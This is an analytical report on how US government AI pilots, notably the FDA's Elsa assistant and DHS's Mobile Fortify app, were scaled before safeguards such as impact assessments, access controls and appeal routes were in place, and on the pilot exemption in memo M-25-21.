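# Why successful AI pilots in government are scaled before their safeguards are in place

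## What a pilot tests, and what wider use requires

Governments usually introduce artificial intelligence (AI) in stages. A public body first runs a pilot, which is a time-limited trial with few users, sites or cases, before deciding on wider use. If it likes the result, it scales the system by adding many more users, cases or data sources, or by giving the software more powers. Wider use calls for safeguards, meaning any measures that prevent, limit, detect or correct harm. Auditors in several countries have examined public AI systems after they were scaled and found some safeguards missing.

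### How fast agencies are adopting AI

The United States publishes a yearly count of the AI uses in its federal agencies. The agencies have used the name "Super Intelligence" for AI since autumn 2026, according to the website of the drug regulator FDA (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 710 uses for 2023 and more than 3,600 for 2025. Among the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% were in pilot or at an earlier stage. The count leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and part of the growth comes from better record-keeping. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 in a year because it changed what it reported, as its spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000 that year.

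The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, of which 77 were still in development. These figures come from *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. Some of the 126 were old projects that the IRS listed late, but 84 began between June 2022 and June 2025, so much of the growth is real. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, has grown faster than other AI. At 11 agencies, its uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

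Each entry in these figures counts once, whether 50 employees use the tool or 50,000. A count of entries therefore doesn't show growth in use, such as the rise in sessions with the IRS's voice and chat bots from over 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, gave a better idea of the scale when he said, according to FedScoop, that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

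### What a pilot is for

Policy pilots predate AI, and *Trying It Out*, a UK government review of them, says their purpose is to test a policy, evaluate it and adjust it where necessary before a national rollout. The Australian Treasury's guide for officials, *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), lists four things for a pilot to establish: how delivery worked in practice, whether there are early signs of the intended results, whether the approach is practical and acceptable to the people involved, and whether it could work at a larger scale.

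On that last point, the Treasury lists questions about effectiveness, simplicity, staff capacity, training, political support, public demand and cost. None of them concerns who may see which data, how to stop the programme quickly, or who answers for its errors. The guide does mention data privacy, as part of the ethics plan for the evaluation. The Treasury wrote it for every kind of policy, not for software in particular, so the omission is hardly a fault. Still, a team could follow all the advice and produce an excellent report that contains nothing about safeguards.

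British policy on AI puts more weight on speed. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* has a "Scan > Pilot > Scale" approach, with light-touch purchasing for pilots, evaluation with published results, and a central service with its own funding to spread successful pilots. Purchasing controls increase only as investment grows. Spending is a rough guide to exposure, though, since a cheap licence can give access to a very sensitive database. The Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) also commits to halting underperforming projects quickly, which removes tools that don't work but does less about tools that work well and lack controls.

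### Who decides at each step

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI assistant to draft its letters to claimants. The programme office responsible for the letters has the idea and makes the case for it. A buyer picks a product and settles the contract, including what the supplier may do with the office's data. A security officer examines the system, and a senior official authorises its use. The programme office then gives the assistant to 50 staff for a few months and reports on how it went. Finally, the agency head or the minister decides whether all 20,000 staff should have it.

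In its AI playbook for governments, the research centre IGC recommends that an internal owner judge the pilot against go/no-go criteria. Its worked example is a tool that flags incomplete building permit applications. The tool runs alongside staff on two weeks of real submissions, then on every application in one district, and is rolled out more widely within eight weeks. Along the way, the builders change the tool to send borderline cases to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, and to give reasons that reviewers can pass on to applicants. A pilot can therefore produce safeguards as well as postpone them, if someone is looking for the faults they would correct.

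In the United States the roles are more formal. As director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, Vought (2025) set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Each agency head names a Chief AI Officer. Large agencies also convene a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of each use, and Vought encouraged agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results the tool is meant to deliver.

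There is a sensible argument for this, since the people who run a service know what harm its errors do, and a distant committee can delay a useful tool for months. But the official who accepts the risk may also be the one who most wants the tool. Chief AI Officers are in a similar position. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" and also requires them to mitigate the risks of higher-impact uses.

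Each approval in the chain also covers only a narrow question. The buyer has judged price and terms, the security officer has judged the system, and the programme office has judged whether the letters got written faster. Nobody has looked at the whole, though a minister who sees three signatures may reasonably assume somebody has.

### The same assistant with 50 users and with 20,000

Three kinds of safeguard matter most for this step. Containment means technical limits on what a system can reach and do, including the means to switch it off or undo its actions. Access control means rules, enforced by software, on who may use a system and which data it and its users may see. An accountability record is a document that names who approved a system, on what evidence, who answers for errors and how people can appeal. In the invented benefits office they might look like this:

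| Safeguard | 50 staff in the pilot | 20,000 staff in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The assistant can write drafts but not send them. The project team can turn it off the same afternoon. | Every office now relies on it, so turning it off requires another way to get letters out. Someone must also be able to find and correct faulty letters already in the post. |
| Access control | The assistant reads files from one office, which the 50 staff could open anyway. | The assistant could reach every claimant's file. Software has to hold each user to their own cases and log what they open. |
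| Accountability record | Everyone knows the project leader and can ring her about a bad letter. | Most staff have never heard of her, and claimants certainly have not. The approval, the responsible official and the route of appeal have to be in writing. |

The users also change when a pilot is expanded. Pilots tend to attract volunteers who are curious about the tool and get close support from the organisers. A general rollout brings in colleagues who have had an hour's training or none, and who may trust a fluent draft more than they should.

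Wider use also reduces the share of letters that can be checked. Suppose each employee sends ten letters a day and a quality team can read 100. In the pilot, with 50 staff, the team reads one letter in five. With 20,000 staff, it reads one in 2,000. Suppose also that the assistant gives the wrong appeal deadline in one letter per thousand. The pilot produces one such letter every two days, and the team may well miss it or put it down to a typing error. At the same error rate, wide use produces 200 a day, and hundreds of people a week lose their right to appeal.

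Scaling can also give a tool more powers without adding users. Most of the IRS's tools against fraud give a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides what to do. GAO found two that act before an employee reviews the case. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged for possible identity theft, and the other pauses refunds. If the benefits office let its assistant send routine letters by itself, the number of users would stay the same, but the pilot's main limit would be gone.

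Suppliers often have a larger role by this stage. Brookings found that before deployment, US agencies' projects were split about evenly between in-house and contracted work, while contractors were involved in 72% of deployed uses. This figure is rough because more than half of all entries didn't say who built the system. When a supplier is involved, it controls some of the containment, so the agency needs a contract that lets it inspect and change the settings.

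### Authorizations, assessments and inventories

US agencies have three main instruments for documenting safeguards. The oldest is the authorization to operate (ATO). *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and "to explicitly accept the risk", based on agreed security and privacy controls. NIST's entry *authorizing official* says that the person who signs formally assumes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. An ATO is thus a gate, which a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone has signed that it does.

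The ATO is a security approval, however. For the letter assistant, it would cover the protection of claimants' data, but not whether the letters state the law correctly. Vought keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the ATO for this kind of reason. The ATO also rests on an assessment at one point in time. Brookings notes that major changes typically trigger a new one, but a security team may not see the move from 50 users to 20,000 on identical software as a major change.

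An impact assessment comes closer to the letters themselves. Before using a system, the agency writes down whom it may affect, how, and what the agency will do about it. Vought's version must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Agencies must write one only for "high-impact" AI, roughly a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, and pilots can be exempt.

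The figure of 3,600 comes from the use case inventory, which a presidential order introduced in December 2020 and Congress put into law two years later. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) divides entries into four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals apply only to high-impact uses in full deployment. A pilot's entry can therefore be complete without showing whether those safeguards exist.

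The letter assistant might not get its own entry in the inventory. OMB lets agencies report common commercial tools collectively, including those that write first drafts of documents, unless the use is high-impact. If the agency reported the assistant that way, the inventory would not show its expansion from 50 to 20,000 staff. Individual entries can also come late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot possible insider threats among its own users, but GAO found that the agency did not add it to its internal list until June 2025.

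### What auditors can and cannot do

An inspector general is an independent investigator and auditor within a single US department. Audit offices, such as GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, are outside the departments, report to the legislature and can compare agencies. Inspectors general and audit offices can both demand documents, interview officials, publish their findings and recommend changes, but they seldom have the power to stop a system.

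They also arrive late, because they examine what an agency has already done. GAO worked on its IRS report from April 2024 to March 2026. During that period, the agency's internal inventory grew from 107 uses to 126 in about six months. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but agreeing to recommendations is easier than carrying them out. Of 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports on IRS work that included AI, the agency had carried out two by December 2025.

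A plainer case involves access control, though not an AI pilot. FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* describes GAO's review of the access that two members of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, had to Treasury payment systems between January and April 2025. GAO found that the two had broken security rules and that the department's own controls fell short. GAO could document the violations and press for better controls, but the people who granted the access were responsible for preventing them.

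### The claim

On one account, a pilot's success causes expansion to outpace safeguards. The benefits office shows how this could happen. With 50 users, attentive people can do by hand much of what software limits and written records must do for 20,000, so the pilot goes well without those safeguards. The pilot report then gives the minister a good reason to expand but no warning that the safeguards are missing.

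Other causes would produce the same gap. An agency might expand a system because a supplier offered a low price, its head had set a deadline, or other departments already had chatbots. The agency would then use the pilot's success to publicise a decision it had made for other reasons, and the safeguards would have been late whatever the pilot's results. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing, for real cases, when the pilot's results came out, when someone decided to expand, and which safeguards existed on that day. It also requires cases where a promising system had to wait, or where one spread with hardly any pilot.

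## The US drug regulator's assistant, Elsa: from pilot to whole agency in a month

On 8 May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had completed a pilot of generative AI with its scientific reviewers, who assess applications for new medicines and medical devices. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, directed all the agency's centres to start deploying the technology immediately and finish by 30 June. The agency launched a chat assistant called Elsa on 2 June, 25 days after the announcement.

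### What the agency published about the pilot

The FDA's evidence was two statements. Makary said he was "blown away" by the pilot's success. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug centre, said review tasks that used to take him three days now took minutes. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quotes a similar story from Makary's launch video, about a reviewer who said that two or three days of work now took six minutes.

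Neither man named the task or said whether the time included checking the output. Checking can make a large difference. Three working days come to about 24 hours, so a reviewer who needs six minutes is about 240 times as fast. If he then spends four hours comparing the output with the original documents, he is only about six times as fast, though that would still be an excellent result.

King & Spalding's *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists what the FDA left out: when the pilot began, which centres took part, how many products it covered and what would have counted as success. *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews in June* (Eglovitch, 2025) adds that the FDA did not specify the types of product or task. King & Spalding's *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* reports that these gaps remained after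 the launch, and the FDA's later announcements about Elsa do not fill them. The FDA has still not published the pilot's size, tasks or error rate, or any comparison with reviewers who worked without the tool.

The reviewers may not have tested Elsa. The consulting company ICF said that the pilot had used ICF's own tool for checking drug labels, according to *A Chihuahua or a Muffin?* (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2025). That tool looks for faults such as missing barcodes and incorrect statements of strength, whereas Elsa is a general assistant for reading, writing and summarising. But the agency claimed that staff had used Elsa thousands of times since testing began in January, according to TechSpot's *FDA claims victory with "Elsa" AI tool launch*. Both accounts may be partly right. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said that staff in different parts of the agency had tried AI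 tools before the launch, according to *FDA* (2025), a news report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. If the celebrated result came from the label checker, it is weak evidence of how well Elsa summarises a clinical trial.

Makary's statements make it doubtful that the pilot led to the decision to expand AI. *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) reports that Makary, who took over after his confirmation in late March 2025, said on the agency's podcast that he had resolved on "Day One" to stop talking about AI and start using it. Yet at the launch he said that he had set his timetable after "a very successful pilot program". Most likely, he wanted to expand AI from the start, and the pilot gave him a success to cite.

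### The safeguards at the launch

Most of the safeguards the FDA announced with Elsa concerned where data could go. The assistant ran in a high-security government cloud, information stayed within the agency, and the models did not train on data companies had submitted. Walsh told the DIA Global Annual Meeting, a drug-industry conference, in June 2025 that the system met the strictest federal security level and had no direct internet access, because a connection might leak companies' confidential material, RAPS reported. These are substantial measures for an agency that holds competing manufacturers' trade secrets.

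The agency relied on its staff to catch errors in Elsa's answers. It used on-screen notices to ask users to verify responses and remind them that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. Walsh also pointed to training, written guidance and the several people who see a document before it leaves the agency. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School was less confident about such checks. He said in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that people tend to trust AI systems and that having a person review everything works less well than it sounds. He recommended benchmarks that compare the tool's work with that of human reviewers. The FDA has published no such comparison for Elsa.

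Some employees said the agency had no rules for using the tool. One told the news site STAT anonymously that there were no guardrails and that in the rush perhaps nobody was "thinking through policy and use", according to the article *FDA rushed out agency-wide AI tool*. Anthony Lee, president of a union chapter that covers 9,000 FDA workers, supported part of this complaint. He told McKay that training for many of them had begun only around the launch, and that they had no answers about whether Elsa would become mandatory or what would guard against bias.

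In reply, an FDA spokesperson told McKay that the agency had clear guidelines on accountability, transparency and expert review. Both statements could be true if the guidelines existed but had not reached most staff.

In January 2025, the agency had already issued draft guidance for companies that use AI in their submissions. It suggested that they explain how they developed the model and assess its risks in a seven-step process. Lisa Dwyer, a lawyer and former FDA deputy chief of staff, told McKay that she hoped and assumed the agency had followed the same process for its own tools.

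### Invented studies and accurate answers

The first reports from users were mixed. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque, anonymously, that when they asked Elsa who led the agency, it named the previous commissioner, because the underlying model's information ended in April 2024. Another user, a reviewer, uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them, compared them with international standards and then checked the answers, finding two minor mistakes. An error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions. The reviewer attributed the better result to Elsa using the uploaded documents instead of relying on what the model had learned in training.

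More serious accounts followed in July, when CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three, possibly including some of the same people, said it cited nonexistent studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that they also said it misrepresented real research. One employee called anything that staff had no time to double-check "unreliable". NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) adds that Elsa could not access many of the documents reviewers needed, which also made it less useful.

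Makary said he had not heard those concerns and that Elsa and its training were voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version. Outsiders cannot check the credibility of anonymous sources, so publishing an error rate for the current version would have been a better answer.

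Walsh's position changed over the summer. In June he told the DIA conference that when staff worked on documents, Elsa had to cite them and so "can't hallucinate", meaning present false statements as facts. He then clarified that this applied only to searches of document libraries, and that otherwise Elsa could hallucinate like any other large language model. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that by July he acknowledged Elsa was no different from many other such models.

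Even his narrower claim goes too far. A system that retrieves passages from a library and makes the model cite them can ensure that the cited document exists, but the model may still misstate what is in it. Rodman told BioSpace that retrieval reduces errors but may make the remaining ones harder to spot. An invented study is fairly easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing, but someone has to read a real study to catch a wrong summary of it.

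The anonymous accounts are somewhat credible on the basic point because several people described the same fault, it is common in this kind of software, and the official in charge accepted that Elsa shared it. Nobody has published a count of how often it happened.

Voluntary use is a weak safeguard because it lets employees decline to use Elsa but gives no choice to the companies whose applications they review or the patients who will take the drugs. Employees may also feel less free to decline when the agency is losing staff. In March 2025 the health secretary had announced plans to lay off 3,500 people at the FDA. The risk depends mostly on what employees use Elsa for, and Makary's descriptions of that varied. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* contrasts his earlier claim that Elsa would revolutionise approvals with his statement to CNN that most staff used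 it for "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

### From chat assistant to agents

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. It said staff could use them for pre-market reviews, validating reviews, inspections and monitoring products already on sale. Using the agents was optional, as it was with Elsa. By then more than 70% of staff were using Elsa, according to the agency's internal data.

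The agency mentioned no pilot of the agents, but it announced a two-month contest in which staff would build their own and demonstrate them in January 2026. It said that agentic systems have built-in guidelines, including human oversight, but did not say which steps an employee must approve. The law firm Mintz wrote in *FDA in Flux* (2025) that quality controls "remain murky". An agent's work is also harder to check when it involves several steps. An agent might collect reports of side effects, summarise them and draft a paragraph for a review. If it misses a report in the first step, an employee who reads only the paragraph will not notice.

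Elsa's access to data also grew. While Makary was still commissioner, the FDA released version 4.0 and merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO. It began connecting Elsa to HALO so staff would no longer have to upload documents to each chat. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said. Uploading had been a crude form of access control, since Elsa could use only what an employee chose to provide. Once Elsa can search all the data, software has to stop a reviewer of one company's drug from retrieving a competitor's manufacturing secrets without a reason. The FDA restated its security level and its ban on training with company data but did not describe how it would limit what each user could retrieve.

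Version 4.0 also added web search. In June 2025 Walsh had called exposure to the internet a big security risk and doubted that Elsa would ever have real-time access. The FDA says Elsa is still not connected to the internet and gets web data through a secure feature. That may be a sound design, but the announcement gives too little detail to judge how much of the original isolation remains.

Elsa was part of a wider expansion. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that the FDA's reported AI uses rose by 148% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The think tank cautions that new reporting requirements may explain some of the growth across HHS, the FDA's parent department. HHS also left out the codes that identify each use from year to year, which makes it hard to tell new tools from renamed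 ones, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

Elsa is too widely used to be exempted as a pilot from the stricter federal rules for high-impact AI, but those rules still do not apply to it because HHS has not classified it as high-impact. HHS put only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in that category, neither of them at the FDA, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, so Elsa's classification is consistent with the FDA's position that its experts verify everything. But if reviewers rely on Elsa's summaries more than the agency assumes, Elsa may belong in the category. Unless HHS reclassifies it, those rules do not require an impact assessment.

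### Who answers for Elsa now

Makary ordered the expansion, and the FDA named Walsh and Sridhar Mantha to coordinate it. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that all three had left by July 2026, Mantha from the post of acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, a regulatory strategist, told Bilodeau that it was no longer clear who led the agency's AI work or how it was governed.

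The responsible offices still exist. An FDA (2026) organisation chart from February places the Office of Digital Transformation, which develops Elsa, under the chief information officer. Under a compliance plan from HHS (2025), the department's chief AI officer coordinates AI governance across its divisions, including the FDA. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, said that AI remained a top priority. In September the agency appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, to provide strategic leadership and help set priorities (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). The description of his role does not make clear whether he accepts the risk of Elsa's errors or can order a centre to stop using it.

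How much the departures matter depends on what the FDA wrote down. A successor can take over responsibility for Elsa if the agency has a full accountability record. If only the people who left knew the reasons, nobody now at the agency can fully explain why the pilot justified the rollout. Walsh might have struggled to explain it even while he was there, since he announced his appointment on 2 May 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA names inaugural chief AI officer*), only six days before the agency declared the pilot complete.

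### What an audit could settle

Employees could tell the press only about the errors they noticed. To find out whether false statements got into actual reviews, an auditor would have to compare a sample of documents that staff prepared with Elsa with the applications themselves. The usage logs, if the agency kept them, would show whether employees mainly used Elsa to summarise meetings or relied on it for scientific judgements. Tests with ordinary user accounts would show which companies' files each employee can reach through Elsa.

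An auditor would also need the pilot report, the security authorization and the staff guidelines, mainly to check their dates. If the guidelines and a measured error rate existed before 8 May 2025, the agency mainly failed to explain itself to its staff and the public. If they came only after the launch, the agency expanded Elsa without knowing how often it was wrong and without telling thousands of employees how to use it.

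## The US rule for high-impact AI and its exemption for pilots

On 3 April 2025, Vought sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, which contains the stricter federal rules that do not cover Elsa. It gave agencies a year to add safeguards to their most consequential AI or stop using it, and it exempts pilots.

### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or substantially affects people's rights or safety. The label applies to each use, so the same software can be high-impact in one office but not in another. Face matching is probably high-impact when police use it to identify a suspect, but it is not when an employee uses it to unlock a phone.

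The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, making decisions on benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. In law enforcement, they include face matching, tracking vehicles in public and scoring people for risk. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official, and OMB can see the reasoning on request.

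Vought did not say how much weight an output must carry to be a principal basis for a decision. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision in one of the 15 categories without being a principal basis for it. But AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't rule that out just because a human reviews the output. The output also only has to be "a" principal basis, so it can qualify even when the official relies on other evidence too.

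### Seven practices and an order to stop

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. Before deployment, they must test the system in a way that reflects real use and complete the impact assessment, including its independent review and signature. If a supplier keeps its model secret, the agency can test it by sending it queries and examining the answers. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The agency must also take feedback from users and the public.

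The fail-safe is a form of containment, and the signed assessment and the appeal route belong in an accountability record. None of the seven practices directly covers access control, which agencies handle mainly through the ATO and privacy rules.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. If a high-impact use still did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. The Biden administration's 2024 memo had already required agencies to stop non-compliant uses from December 2024, according to the legal analysis site Just Security.

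Agencies could also use the extra time for new tools. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before deployment, but it sets no separate deadline for documenting the safeguards on systems launched during the year. An agency could therefore launch a high-impact tool in May 2025 and treat its safeguards as due in April 2026.

### The exemption for pilots

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

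- It is of limited scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

Some exemption for pilots makes sense because an agency can't fully test a tool until people use it in real work, and a small trial is a safer way to do that than a national rollout.

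But the memo sets no maximum number of users, sites, cases or days. It does not require an end date in the certification or limit renewals. OMB added little in its inventory guidance, which defines a pilot as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". The guidance refers readers to the memo's paragraph on waivers for further context, instead of the one on pilots.

It is also unclear whether a pilot's size is measured by the number of staff using the system or the number of people it affects. Suppose 40 officers test licence plate readers that record 5,000 cars a day. The trial involves few staff, but in six months it produces about 900,000 records of people's movements. The drivers can't realistically opt out, so the third condition doesn't protect them.

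When a pilot becomes a deployment, the exemption ends and all seven practices apply. Under the memo, the testing and the signed impact assessment should be complete before then, but the agency decides when a pilot has become a deployment. The Chief AI Officer certifies the start of a pilot, but nobody has to certify its end, and an agency whose assessment is late has a reason to keep calling the tool a pilot. The memo treats a major change of scope as a "significant modification" that calls for reassessment. A pilot that grows from 50 users to 20,000 would fit that description, but it may have no first assessment to update.

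The public inventory can't show the change either, because it has one date field for both the start of a pilot and the start of operations. In the inventory it posted in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed a Coast Guard tool as a pilot with a date of September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The tool, which looks for people in distress in the water, had been running for 16 months by then, so a reader can't tell whether it was a long pilot or a deployment mislabeled as a pilot.

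A waiver, the memo's other formal exception, takes more work than the pilot exemption. The Chief AI Officer must find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Certifying a pilot doesn't require such a finding, a separate report to OMB or a published summary. An agency that is behind on its safeguards therefore has good reason to choose the pilot exemption over a waiver.

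### The deadline of 3 April 2026

A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* found that agencies had marked hundreds of their active AI uses as high-impact at the end of 2025. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and compared their answers with the inventories for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

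| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Full compliance, with any non-compliant use paused or stopped | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| Veterans Affairs | Full compliance | Answers on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
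| State | No use decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | No use stopped for non-compliance | No risk levels for any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | A records system relabelled as not high-impact; safeguards incomplete for its one deployed high-impact use |
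| Energy | No comment | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact; one waiver |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | No response | No update |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses in the first place.

Most of this is self-attestation, meaning an office's own statement that it meets a requirement. NASA's statement did not match its own inventory. Auditors independently checked the Agriculture Department and found that it had failed to meet the rule (covered in a later section).

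Some of the silent departments were known to have unfinished work. Some time before the deadline, parts of the Justice Department had still not completed their assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because everyone had known the deadline for a year.

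FedScoop described only one waiver, in which the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

### Which new labels are convincing

A change of label can be legitimate, because agencies made their first classifications quickly and some were probably too cautious. One way to judge a change is to ask what an official would do without the AI's output, and whether the official would notice if it were wrong. An agency with good answers should be able to publish them, and M-25-21 appears to require this, since agencies must release a summary and justification for each "determination".

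The four changes at Veterans Affairs suggest that the rule is working as intended. If the inventory is accurate, the department stopped using four live tools, as the memo requires when safeguards are missing.

The Energy Department's two relabelled uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, included Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant. Such a tool mostly produces drafts and summaries with no legal effect, so the new label is probably right for ordinary work. It would be wrong if managers used the assistant to rank job applicants, and the department did not explain how it had ruled out such uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's records system is similar, because filing documents rarely decides anyone's rights, but an automatic decision to destroy or withhold a record could.

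DHS posted its own update in July, more than three months late, and FedScoop compared it with the January version. DHS gave a reason for downgrading one tool, a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud. It said the tool is an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for decisions. That is arguable, because a false match could lead an officer to suspect an honest applicant, but outsiders can at least challenge the reason because DHS stated it.

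Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within DHS, gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers. It also deleted its published answers on safeguards, which anyone would need to check whether the new label is correct.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, moved its licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE deleted every safeguard answer, all of them "in progress", and did not explain the change. M-25-21 doesn't say whether a deployed system can become a pilot again. The new label might be fair if ICE had cut the tool back to a few sites with an end date, but it reported no such reduction. On the public evidence, this is the most likely case of avoidance, because the new label removed an overdue obligation and nothing else is known to have changed.

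The same update included changes in the other direction. DHS reclassified as high-impact a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which checks airline passengers, and described the tool's safeguards. ICE retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other had screened job applicants' résumés since January 2026.

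FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it presumed to be high-impact but had determined were not. This determination freed nearly half of the 97 uses from the minimum practices, usually because the AI only supported a human decision.

Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, disputes that reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. She argues that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. Taken literally, this would make almost any search tool high-impact, since every result influences its reader a little. Her example of surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The towers' software assesses whether a moving object is probably a person and alerts agents, and DHS says that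 it "merely alerts". But agents can't watch the whole border, so they go where the software alerts them and have no independent way to notice what it didn't flag.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems search government records and return possible matches with biographical details. The app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

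A small trial can miss errors that are common at this size. Suppose a system wrongly matches a face with one stored image in ten million. In a trial with 10,000 stored images, it makes about one false match in a thousand searches, and the testers may never see one. With 1.2 billion images, it makes about 120 false matches in every search. Real systems may search only part of a database and rank the results, but an agency has to test at full scale to know how well these methods work.

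ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, 47 days after Vought issued M-25-21, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. In the inventory's January 2026 version, eight months later, ICE classed the app as deployed and high-impact and reported that it had an ATO. But ICE described the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as "in progress". ICE also wrote that it had not tested or evaluated the underlying models because they belong to CBP, whose supplier is NEC.

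DHS has not published when ICE finished the impact assessment. ICE can't have finished it before late January 2026, at least eight months after the launch. An update dated 12 June 2026 still lists the app as deployed and high-impact and states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The inventory form records whether an agency has completed an assessment, but not when, so outsiders can't tell whether ICE met the April deadline or should have switched the app off.

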